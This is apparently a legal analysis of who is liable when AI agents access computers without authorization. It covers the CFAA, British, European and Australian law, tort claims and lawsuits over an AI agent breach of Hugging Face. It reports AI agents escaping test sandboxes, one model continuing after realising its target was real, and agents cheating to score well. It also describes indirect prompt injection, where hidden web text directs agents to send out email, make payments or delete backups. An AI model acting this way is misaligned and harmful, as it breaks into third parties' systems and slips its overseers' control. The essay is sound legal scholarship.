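Suppose a provider runs a hacking exercise and tells its AI agent that every machine it can reach is part of a simulation. The provider believes this, but a supplier has left the internet connection open. The agent breaks into a real company's system and copies customer records. This is close to one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

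| Standard | What the provider must have done or thought | Is the provider liable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the AI agent to enter a real company's system without permission | No, it wanted an attack on a fictional target | A message showing that staff chose the real company |
| Knowledge | Knew, or was practically certain, that the agent was entering such a system | No, it thought the machines were cut off | An employee noticing the intrusion and letting it continue |
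| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of this and ignored it | Probably not, unless someone suspected the connection was open | An earlier leak from the same test environment |
| Negligence | Failed to take the care a reasonable provider would take | Probably, because checking the connection would have been cheap | Proper checks that a hidden fault defeated |
| Strict liability | Ran the agent that broke in | Yes | Only proof that a different agent did it |

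The CFAA's access offence requires at least knowledge, so on these facts the provider would probably not have violated it. If the provider ran the same test today, its conduct would be harder to defend under the recklessness standard, because every company in the field has now heard of simulated exercises that turned out to be connected to the internet.

The table covers only what people at the provider thought, but in some of Anthropic's runs the model worked out that the target was real and continued. Ohm's substitution would make this decisive, because an employee who did the same would have known from that moment that the access was unauthorized. As courts now apply the standards, the model's discovery changes nothing unless a person learned of it in time. It would still be useful evidence of negligence, since it shows that the provider could have detected the mistake by monitoring the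 model's reasoning.

A lawsuit in California may test a slightly different rule. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under the CDAFA, the state's computer access law. The group wants an injunction, not money, to stop unauthorized access by OpenAI and its AI agents. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Under the federal appeals court's reading of the CDAFA, only the access has to be knowing, so the group would not have to prove that OpenAI knew it lacked permission. It would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, not just that OpenAI's software accessed them.

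### Instructions planted by a third party

In the cases so far, nobody wanted the intrusion. An AI agent can also break in because an outsider has tricked it. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the pages has text, invisible to people, containing instructions for any AI agent to open the user's email and send the contents to a stranger. The agent follows them. The stranger had the criminal intent but never touched the email account, and the agent got in with the user's own login.

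Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article by Khanna in the *Cornell Policy Review*, describes planted text with instructions for AI agents to reveal credentials, make a $5,000 PayPal payment or delete backups. OpenAI has said the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Khanna doubts that § 1030(a)(2) covers the attacker, who only put words on a web page. The AI agent was allowed to read the page and then opened the email with valid credentials. On this view, nobody passed through a closed gate in the sense of *Van Buren*.

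The gap is probably smaller than Khanna suggests. In the Comet case, the Ninth Circuit treated the AI agent as a tool and attributed the access to the user, who had directed it. In the hotel example, the user directed a price search, but the attacker directed the step into the email account. This makes the attacker more like a thief who takes over someone's laptop remotely. The user's login gives the attacker no more permission than a stolen password would.

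Planting text for an AI agent to read differs from phoning a bank and persuading a clerk to look up an account, which isn't access to the bank's computer. The attacker's lawyer could compare the two, but a clerk is a person who decides whether to help. If an agent is only a tool when its user directs it, it is hard to see why it should be treated like an independent clerk when a criminal directs it. It also shouldn't matter that the attacker didn't know whose agent would read the page. Morris didn't know whose computers his worm would enter either, and like Morris, the attacker meant the software to go where the attacker had no permission to go.

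Khanna also compares planted instructions to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary website form and the database carries them out. Kerr, whom Khanna quotes, considers this unauthorized because it is "contrary to the intended function" of the software. The Second Circuit said much the same about Morris's use of the mail program. The comparison is imperfect, because an SQL attacker sends the command to the victim's server, while someone planting text waits for an AI agent to find it. But in both cases the attacker issues commands through a channel meant for ordinary text.

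Other provisions may fit better, depending on what the attacker wanted:

- **Deleted or altered data.** Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers an attacker whose planted text makes an AI agent delete backups. It requires intentional damage but no access by the attacker, which avoids the argument about clerks. Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as "a program, information, code, or command", but the word "information" surely covers a sentence. The harder part is proving that the attacker caused the damage when the agent's own processing came in between. An attacker who wrote the text to produce exactly that result would have a weak defence.
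- **A fraudulent payment.** Section 1030(a)(4) covers accessing a computer without authorization, with intent to defraud, and obtaining something of value. The PayPal example fits the fraud part well, but the prosecutor would again have to show that the attacker accessed a computer.
- **Stolen passwords.** Section 1030(a)(6) covers trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. It fits an attacker who collects logins from AI agents and sells them. An attacker who keeps a password and uses it to log in commits the ordinary access offence.

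The statute also punishes attempts, so someone who plants such text may be guilty even if every AI agent ignores it. The hardest case is when the attacker copies data, because § 1030(a)(5)(A) requires damage and the attacker may have left everything intact. A prosecutor would then need to prove that the access was unauthorized.

Khanna proposes extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. That definition is an awkward place for the rule because it describes the person who has access, who in these cases is the victim. It would be clearer to say that anyone who deliberately causes software to enter a computer without authorization has accessed that computer.

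The user has done nothing wrong under an intent-based standard, but under strict liability she could be liable to the owner of any system that the attacker made her AI agent enter. The provider is in a weaker position, since it knows such attacks are common. Khanna would require companies that deploy AI agents to take reasonable precautions, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over leaving its website open to SQL injection. The duty could only be one of reasonable care, because nobody knows how to prevent every attack.

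### Fair notice and gaps in accountability

The best argument for keeping an intent-based standard in the CFAA is that it protects ordinary users. A person who sends an AI agent to find a cheap hotel can't predict each page it will open, and may not understand a log of what it did. If unauthorized access were an offence regardless of intent, that person could commit a federal crime without any warning. Small developers would be at risk too, since they can't control how strangers use software they have published. A court that relaxed the intent requirement to help a hacked company recover its costs would also relax it for prosecutors.

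But an intent-based standard can leave no one accountable for serious intrusions. *Law-Following AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if humans performed them. If no person intends these actions, an offence defined by intent won't cover them, however much harm they do.

An intent-based standard can also discourage a provider from monitoring its AI agents. A provider that monitors them closely will find evidence that some misbehave, and that evidence could later prove that it knew. Wilful blindness covers a provider that already suspects something, but not one that never set up any monitoring. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to weaken a safeguard, because a careful risk assessment can be a defence to a charge of recklessness. This is sensible, but the same document would also prove that the company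 was aware of the risk. A provider gains nothing from ignorance under a negligence standard, because a reasonable provider would have monitored its agents.

Strict liability closes the gap completely. Senator Josh Hawley summed up its appeal at the September hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, quoted by ABC News, compared a provider to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The common law is stricter than his comparison suggests, because it traditionally holds the owner of a wild animal liable even if the cage was locked. But most AI agents order groceries and book hotels, which makes them more like dogs than tigers. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability would deter companies from using AI agents at all unless they had practical ways to manage and insure against the risk.

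Gervais and Nay suggest a criminal offence that would not require intent to intrude. Existing law punishes people who recklessly endanger others, even if nobody gets hurt. A legislature could similarly punish deploying a dangerous AI system without adequate controls. A company would be judged on a decision its staff made, such as resuming hacking tests after learning that agents had escaped, rather than on whether they foresaw the particular victim. Gervais and Nay warn that a broad version of this offence could discourage useful work, and they would keep criminal law as a backstop.

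An offence limited to people who knew of a serious risk would reasonably protect users and small developers, because few of them would know of one. It would not cover the company in the simulated exercise, whose fault was failing to check a connection. For that kind of carelessness, compensation seems more fitting than a conviction. A claim for compensation would have to rest on ordinary negligence law, because the CFAA requires intentional access and bars civil suits over negligently designed software.

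## The same questions under British, European and Australian law

Other legislatures define access and authorization more fully than Congress did in the CFAA, and some of their definitions would change the result for an AI agent. The extent of the change can only be predicted from the statutes' wording and older cases, because no reported decision in Britain, the European Union or Australia has yet applied a computer misuse offence to an AI agent.

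Amazon could bring its case because the CFAA lets victims sue. The British and Australian provisions only create crimes, and the European directive only requires member states to create them. A shop in those places would have to persuade a prosecutor to bring charges or sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract. This may be one reason why courts there have had no such case.

### Causing a computer to perform a function

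Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data in any computer. The intended access must be unauthorized, and the person must know this at the time. They don't have to gain access, so typing a guessed password into someone else's account is an offence even if the guess is wrong. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

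The computer that performs the function can be the person's own. Section 17 defines securing access as causing a computer to do something that alters, copies, moves, uses or displays the data. Under these definitions, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet would be hard to repeat in Britain. It depended on who had entered Amazon's servers, but a British prosecutor would not need to show that Perplexity had entered anything. Perplexity's instructions make the customer's laptop perform a function in order to display data that Amazon holds. The user and the provider could both satisfy this part of the offence, wherever the browser runs.

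The argument would then be about permission. Under section 17(5), a person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control access of that kind and have no consent from anyone who is. A shop is normally entitled to control access to its own servers. The Act requires consent to access "by him", meaning by the particular person. This helps a shop that has consented to access by its customers but not by the companies that make their AI agents. The provider's best answer is that customers control access to their own order histories and can share that access.

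### Police checks and credit card accounts

*DPP v Bignell* (1997) had almost the same facts as *Van Buren*. Two police constables, Paul Bignell and Victoria Parker, were having an affair. The Independent reported that they used the police national computer to run six checks on two cars belonging to the new boyfriend of Bignell's wife. The High Court held that they had committed no offence under section 1, because they were allowed to use the computer, though not for this purpose. Lord Justice Pill said that prosecutors could have charged them under the Data Protection Act instead.

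Two years later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected much of that reasoning in *ex parte Allison*. According to the Society for Computers and Law's case report, *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a credit analyst at American Express in Florida was authorized to open the records of customers who owed the company money. She could also open accounts she had not been told to work on, and she did, passing on details that her accomplices used to forge credit cards.

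The lower courts had followed *Bignell* and found no unauthorized access, but the Lords disagreed. They held that permission to see one piece of data does not extend to other data "of the same kind", so the analyst needed permission for the particular accounts she opened. They also held that controlling access means being entitled to authorize it, and that being allowed to operate the computer is not enough. This weakens the provider's argument about order histories, since a customer who can open a page is not necessarily entitled to authorize a company's access to it.

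*Allison* also largely answers, for Britain, a question that footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open: whether a limit on access has to be technical. The software let the analyst into the accounts, and only her employer's instructions limited which ones she could work on. Her access to the others was still unauthorized, so a limit set by instructions can be enough in Britain.

A ban on AI agents is less clearly a limit of this sort. Lord Hobhouse, who gave the main speech in *Allison*, linked the "kind" of access to the acts listed in section 17, so permission to view data might not include permission to copy or alter it. On that reading, an AI agent that displays an order history gets the same kind of access as a customer who opens it themselves.

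The result in *Bignell* may still be right, because the constables had asked an operator to search the database for them. The case note *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another* explains that the operator was authorized to answer police officers' requests made in the proper form, and did not exceed that authority. If the constables had asked an AI agent, this explanation would fail, because software has no authority of its own. A court would have to consider what the constables themselves were allowed to do.

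### Implied consent and the email bomb

Many computer owners let the public use their machines without explicitly giving permission. The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) concerned the limits of that implied consent. David Lennon was 16 when the insurance company D&G fired him. He downloaded a program called Avalanche, set it to "mail until stopped", and sent the company at least half a million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. Prosecutors charged him under an earlier version of section 3, which covered unauthorized changes to a computer's contents. A district judge dismissed the case because the company's servers existed to receive email.

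The High Court sent the case back. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder, who consents to visitors walking up the path but not to burglars, or to having the letter box choked with rubbish. The company had consented to emails meant to communicate with it, but not to emails meant to disrupt its system. Purpose therefore mattered in a way it had not in *Bignell*.

Three details of the judgments bear on AI agents:

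- Lennon's lawyer wanted the court to consider each email separately. Jack looked at the conduct as a whole, because Lennon had the same purpose throughout and had set everything going by starting the program. Someone who launches an AI agent to flood a shop with requests could not defend the requests one by one.
- To decide what Lennon knew, Jack suggested considering what answer he would have expected if he had asked the company whether he might start Avalanche. Many shops would probably agree to a price comparison. Perplexity didn't have to guess, because Amazon had already refused.
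- Lord Justice Keene thought that a company might be taken to accept merely unwanted emails if it hadn't configured its server to exclude them. By analogy, a shop that dislikes AI agents but does nothing to stop them may be taken to accept them on its public pages. A block would count for more than it does in Wu's account of American law.

Jack also doubted that a false sender's name always makes an email unauthorized, since the email might be a harmless joke. An AI agent would therefore not lose the shop's implied consent merely by looking like an ordinary copy of Chrome.

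### Knowledge when nobody is watching

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, considers how offences that require a guilty mind apply when software acts with little supervision. As in American law, a person, not the system, must have had the required knowledge.

The paper gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more business and starts making them, and no employee checks the messages. Misleading investors in this way is a crime if done knowingly or recklessly, but the company didn't know about the statements. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and acted unreasonably in taking it, which may be difficult if the system had been carefully tested. The Law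 Commission makes no proposal, and points out that the law already leaves some harm caused by people unpunished.

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act is harder to satisfy than the offence in this example, because recklessness about authorization is not enough. Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison for an unauthorized act done with intent to impair a computer or recklessness about impairing it. But the person must still know that the act is unauthorized, so the recklessness concerns only the impairment. The CFAA's provision on reckless damage has much the same structure.

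The government plans to amend the Act, mainly to benefit security researchers. It announced the reforms in May 2026 in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers* reported that they would form part of the National Security Bill. *UK* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions new police powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order. The text of section 1 that the official legislation site published in August contained no new defence.

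The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that people briefed on the planned defence described it as very narrow. It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They would need British nationality and an accreditation that about 300 people hold. They would also have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans don't address whether a scan by an AI agent would qualify. Such a scan arguably should qualify if the agent is only a tool. But an agent may exploit a weakness before the researcher notices, and the defence would then no longer apply. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

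### "Without right" in Europe

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Britain, Australia and the United States have all joined, requires countries to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Countries may narrow the offence, for example to people who breach a security measure or act dishonestly. The convention's explanatory report treats the owner of a public website as consenting to visits from any web user, and does not regard using a bot to find and retrieve information as wrongful in itself. That reasoning fits an AI agent comparing prices on public pages, but offers little guidance on agents that use logged-in accounts.

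Directive 2013/40/EU makes one of those optional conditions part of the European minimum. Under Article 3, member states must punish intentional access without right when it is committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor "another right holder" of the system or part of it has authorised it, or if national law doesn't permit it. A customer might claim to be a right holder of the part that contains their account. British law offers less support for that claim because its test is entitlement to control access.

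Under recital 17 of the directive's preamble, a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if it is the only reason the access was unauthorized. American courts took more than a decade to get close to that position. Recitals guide interpretation but don't have the force of the articles, and the directive sets only a minimum, so national laws can go further. French law, for instance, punishes fraudulently entering or remaining in a computer system whether or not anyone infringed a security measure.

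### Restricted data in Australia

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a crime to intentionally cause access to restricted data, or modify it, knowing that this is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. Restricted data means data in a computer that an access control system protects. The offence therefore requires something like the American gate, but the gate has to protect the data, and the intruder doesn't have to break it. Someone who logs in with a borrowed password has accessed restricted data, as has someone who exploits a bug.

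Section 476.2 adds that a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. As in Britain, this could include a provider whose servers determine what the agent clicks. Under the same section, access is not unauthorized merely because the person had an ulterior purpose. The US Supreme Court later reached roughly the same conclusion about Van Buren's licence plate search.

### A shopping AI agent used against the terms

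Suppose a customer uses an AI agent to log in to their account and reorder coffee filters, although the shop's terms ban AI agents. In Europe, the customer is fairly safe under any national law that follows the directive closely. They used a valid password, so they infringed no security measure, and recital 17 excludes liability based only on a breach of the terms.

In Britain and Australia, the shop could argue that it let the customer see the order history only if no AI agent was involved. *Allison* partly supports that argument, because it shows that an instruction can limit access. But the analyst in that case opened other people's accounts, while the customer opens their own. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the customer knew the access was unauthorized, and few people read a shop's terms. A popup like the one Amazon showed Muse's users would make it harder for the customer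 to claim ignorance, though they could still honestly believe that they could use their account as they liked.

The provider faces more legal risk if the shop has told it to stay out. Keeping the browser on the customer's laptop, which protected Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit, would help the provider much less in Britain or Australia, because both laws apply to whoever caused the access. The shop's letter would show that the provider knew of the refusal. The provider's remaining defence would be that the customer's permission was enough, or at least that it believed so, since both offences require knowledge that the access is unauthorized. That defence is plausible while no court has ruled on the point, but a ruling against another provider would make it much weaker.

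Liability under European law would depend mainly on how the AI agent got in. Logging in with the customer's password doesn't infringe a security measure, but changing the software to get past a block aimed at AI agents might. The directive doesn't define "security measure". A shop would argue that any technical block qualifies, while the agent's provider would argue that a block meant to protect advertising income isn't for security. I expect courts would be more receptive to the shop if the block also stopped fraudsters.

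### A break-in that nobody asked for

If a company asks its AI agent for research on public spending and the agent breaks into a government server to get unpublished figures, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, the intrusion is plainly unauthorized under all three laws. But the offence is hard to prove against anyone.

Under British law, the company caused a computer to perform a function, but it intended only to access published figures, which was allowed. Section 1 doesn't require the intent to concern any particular data or computer, so it would cover a company that told an AI agent to break into whatever it could find, as Morris's worm did, but not one that intended only lawful access. British law also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse, but this fits the seller of a hacking tool better than a provider whose research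 assistant breaks into a computer. The assistant's intrusion isn't even a section 1 offence if no person knows that the access is unauthorized.

The directive leads to the same result because it requires intent, and recital 17 excludes people who don't know that their access is unauthorized. Under Australian law, a prosecutor would also have to show that an access control system protected the files OpenAI's agent read, which is difficult because the agent used no account or password. If the agency had left the files at an unlisted address, even a person who read them deliberately might not have committed the offence.

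Australian law does, however, make it easier to prove a company's guilty mind. Under section 12.3 of the Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. A single surprising intrusion would not be enough, but a company would be at much greater risk of conviction if its staff had repeatedly seen AI agents enter other people's systems and had let the runs continue because the results were useful.

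The British Act applies if either the accused or the target computer was in the country at the time. It could therefore cover an American provider whose AI agent enters a server in Leeds, as well as a test run in London that reaches a computer abroad.

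## Who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its permission

If an AI agent breaks into a computer and nobody at the company running it intended the break-in, the company has probably not violated the CFAA. It may still owe the victim compensation under tort law, which often requires only carelessness. Courts have hardly begun to apply tort law to AI agents. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over AI agents that follow an ambiguous instruction or exceed their authorization because of a hallucination.

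### What a user risks

A platform's most direct claim against a user is for breach of contract. A customer who accepts terms that ban AI agents and then uses one to shop there breaches those terms. But contract damages only compensate for a loss, and an AI agent that buys a packet of coffee filters causes the platform almost no loss. Closing the account is cheaper than suing and doesn't require a court, but it can hurt the customer badly if the account holds gift card credit, purchased films or a small business's sales history.

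Users may have to pay for purchases they didn't want. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets people form a contract through their software even if nobody reviewed the deal. Its official commentary treats the software as a tool of the person using it. So a customer whose AI agent orders 40 packets instead of 4 will usually have to pay for all 40, unless the shop accepts returns or should have noticed the mistake.

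The customer's bank may not help either. Federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized electronic payments from a bank account to $50 if they report the problem quickly. But if the consumer gave someone their card or access code, that person's payments don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Congress wrote that exception in 1978 with human helpers in mind, but it could also cover a user who has given a provider their card details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a purchase that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, reportedly made without authorization, and suggests that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

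An ordinary user is unlikely to face criminal charges, but the Ninth Circuit worried about the possibility in the Comet case, mentioning conspiracy and aiding. If Perplexity had committed a crime by entering Amazon's store, a customer who asked Comet to shop there might have agreed to that crime or helped with it. But conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the offence, and aiding requires an intention to help it succeed. A customer who only wants to buy paper towels has made no such agreement and has no such intention. A user who continues after reading a warning that the store forbids AI agents is in a weaker position.

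The same theories could make a provider liable for a user's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not become conspirators merely by knowing what the supplies were for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had promoted bulk sales of morphine to a small-town doctor. The provider of a general shopping agent resembles the sugar merchants, but one that advertised its agent as a way into other people's accounts would look more like the drug company.

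### Negligence claims against providers

A plaintiff who sues a provider for negligence must prove that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Duty is seldom the main difficulty in California, where Civil Code § 1714 makes people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care.

To prove a breach, a plaintiff could use the warnings that OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might answer that its competitors took no more care, which is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, and argued that few tugs carried radios. The court still held them responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

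A bigger obstacle can be that courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. A gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected the businesses' claims because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A company that spends $200,000 investigating a break-in could face the same objection. Its argument would be stronger if the AI agent altered or deleted data on its computers, which a court might treat as property damage, than if the agent only copied files.

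Users have a contract with the provider, so they can sue for broken promises, and the rule that limits negligence claims for purely financial losses doesn't block them. But the provider wrote the contract, which may cap damages or exclude liability for the agent's mistakes.

### AI agents as defective products

Product liability can be strict, meaning that the plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Plaintiffs already use this theory against AI companies in cases unrelated to computer access. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT combines strict liability with negligence, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

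California has two tests for a defective design, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if the design caused the injury and the maker can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test could help someone whose AI agent cancelled two gym plans instead of one. The provider would have to explain why it let the agent take an irreversible step without asking first, and sparing users the annoyance of extra questions may not be a good enough reason.

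But product liability normally covers injuries to people and damage to other property, so the gym member's lost money might not qualify. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The text published by the U.S. Congress has separate sections on developer liability, deployer liability, and "unconscionable liability limitations".

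The theory fits the Hugging Face attack less well than it fits a consumer's complaint. Strict liability applies to companies that put a product on the market, and an experimental model in a company's own tests is not yet on the market. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley on AI agents: "at the end of the day, they're a product". That description is fair for Comet, but not for a research model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

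### The employer analogy

Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

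The most famous statement of the rule comes from *Joel v. Morison*. A servant's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a London street where, according to the master, the cart had no reason to be. The judge told the jury that a master is liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, even against the master's implied orders, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own".

If OpenAI's agents had been employees, the attack on Hugging Face would look more like a detour than a frolic, because they were trying to get a good score on a task the company had set. OpenAI could reply that it wanted an honest measurement, which cheating defeated. But an employee who breaks the rules to meet a target often remains within the scope of employment, and a ban on the method doesn't necessarily change that. The agents also had no personal errand, such as visiting a friend. If a frolic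 requires a purpose of one's own, software may never go on one, and the provider would be liable for nearly everything its agents did.

That result is a reason to be cautious about the analogy. Vicarious liability also depends on a wrong by the employee, who can be sued personally, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could get around this by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This is close to Paul Ohm's substitution of employees for AI agents. It is easier to defend in a claim for compensation than in a prosecution, because a civil claim doesn't expose a defendant without a guilty mind to prison.

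With a consumer's AI agent, the court would also have to decide whether the user or the provider is the employer. Courts have faced a similar question when one employer lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The hirer had told the driver what to lift, but the authority remained liable because it controlled how the driver worked the crane. Similarly, a user who says "order paper towels" chooses the job, while the provider shapes how the AI agent does it. This analogy suggests that the provider would be liable when the method was at fault, and the user when the instruction itself was harmful.

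### What a platform can claim without the CFAA

A platform that can't prove unauthorized access may still sue the provider for getting customers to break their contracts with it. The platform must show that the provider knew of the contracts and deliberately encouraged the breach, and that the breach caused a loss. A cease-and-desist letter that mentions the terms is strong evidence of that knowledge. Lost advertising income, which normally doesn't count as loss under the CFAA, might count here. If the provider accepted the platform's terms itself, the platform can sue it directly for breach. LinkedIn eventually won against hiQ on such a claim, and hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000.

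Trespass to chattels, a tort about interference with other people's belongings, covers some automated visits to websites. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a price comparison service was sending bots to eBay about 100,000 times a day, and a federal court ordered it to stop. The bots made up only about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the court feared that others would do the same. California's supreme court took a narrower view of the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the court found no trespass because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Under *Hamidi*, a shop that objects to AI agents would have to show that they slowed its servers or caused similar harm.

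Trespass is an intentional tort, so it is a poor fit for a break-in that no one at the provider expected. A victim with no claim in contract or for an intentional wrong must rely mainly on negligence, where the rule on financial losses makes recovery difficult.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California Civil Code § 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A provider therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody at the company chose to attack the victim and that the AI agent acted alone. The section also applies to a shopper whose agent damages someone else's account, because the shopper "used" the AI.

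The section removes a defence but does not create a claim. A plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness, causation and harm, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a statute requires knowledge, the plaintiff has to prove that too. A company may still say it didn't know, because that denies part of the plaintiff's case rather than blaming the software.

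A provider can't plead that its AI agent broke in of its own accord, but it can try to show that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to break in. The two arguments may rely on the same evidence, but looking at how courts treat human intermediaries can help separate them. If someone carelessly leaves a gun on a table and a thief shoots a stranger with it, the thief's free choice may relieve the owner of liability. Section 1714.46 stops a company from claiming that its software's choice has the same effect, though the company can still dispute whether it was careless.

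### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relies on § 1714.46 in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", California's term for code such as a worm or virus.

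The CDAFA covers anyone who "causes to be accessed" a computer, but the CFAA's access offence has no such phrase. The phrase didn't help Amazon in the Comet case, because the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer had caused the access. OpenAI can't attribute its agents' access to a customer, because it wrote the instructions and ran the agents itself.

Knowledge will be harder to prove. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. In its complaint, LASST stresses that OpenAI resumed the tests two days after taking the compromised package server offline. This is good evidence that the company knew its agents had been escaping, but it doesn't show that anyone knew they were entering Hugging Face's computers. LASST therefore needs the court to accept more general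 knowledge as sufficient.

LASST also has to explain why it, rather than Hugging Face, may sue. The CDAFA gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break other laws. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. This may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. But OpenAI could argue that LASST gives briefings about AI incidents anyway.

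Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks for injunctions and its lawyers' fees. One of the injunctions would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, or causing others to access them, including through AI agents. OpenAI could accept that order and change very little, because it denies having knowingly attacked anyone. An order requiring specific precautions, such as halting a test whenever an agent reaches the internet, would do more to prevent another attack.

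LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" but rejects the lawsuit.

### California's own lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. According to the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. Both claims largely avoid the question of who accessed Hugging Face. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing.

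A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safe roads or clean air. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended any particular intrusion. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. Critics of such cases object that a manufacturer loses control of its product after selling it, but OpenAI can't raise that objection about its own tests. It could argue instead that break-ins at a limited number of organisations are private wrongs that those organisations can pursue themselves, not an injury to the public as a whole.

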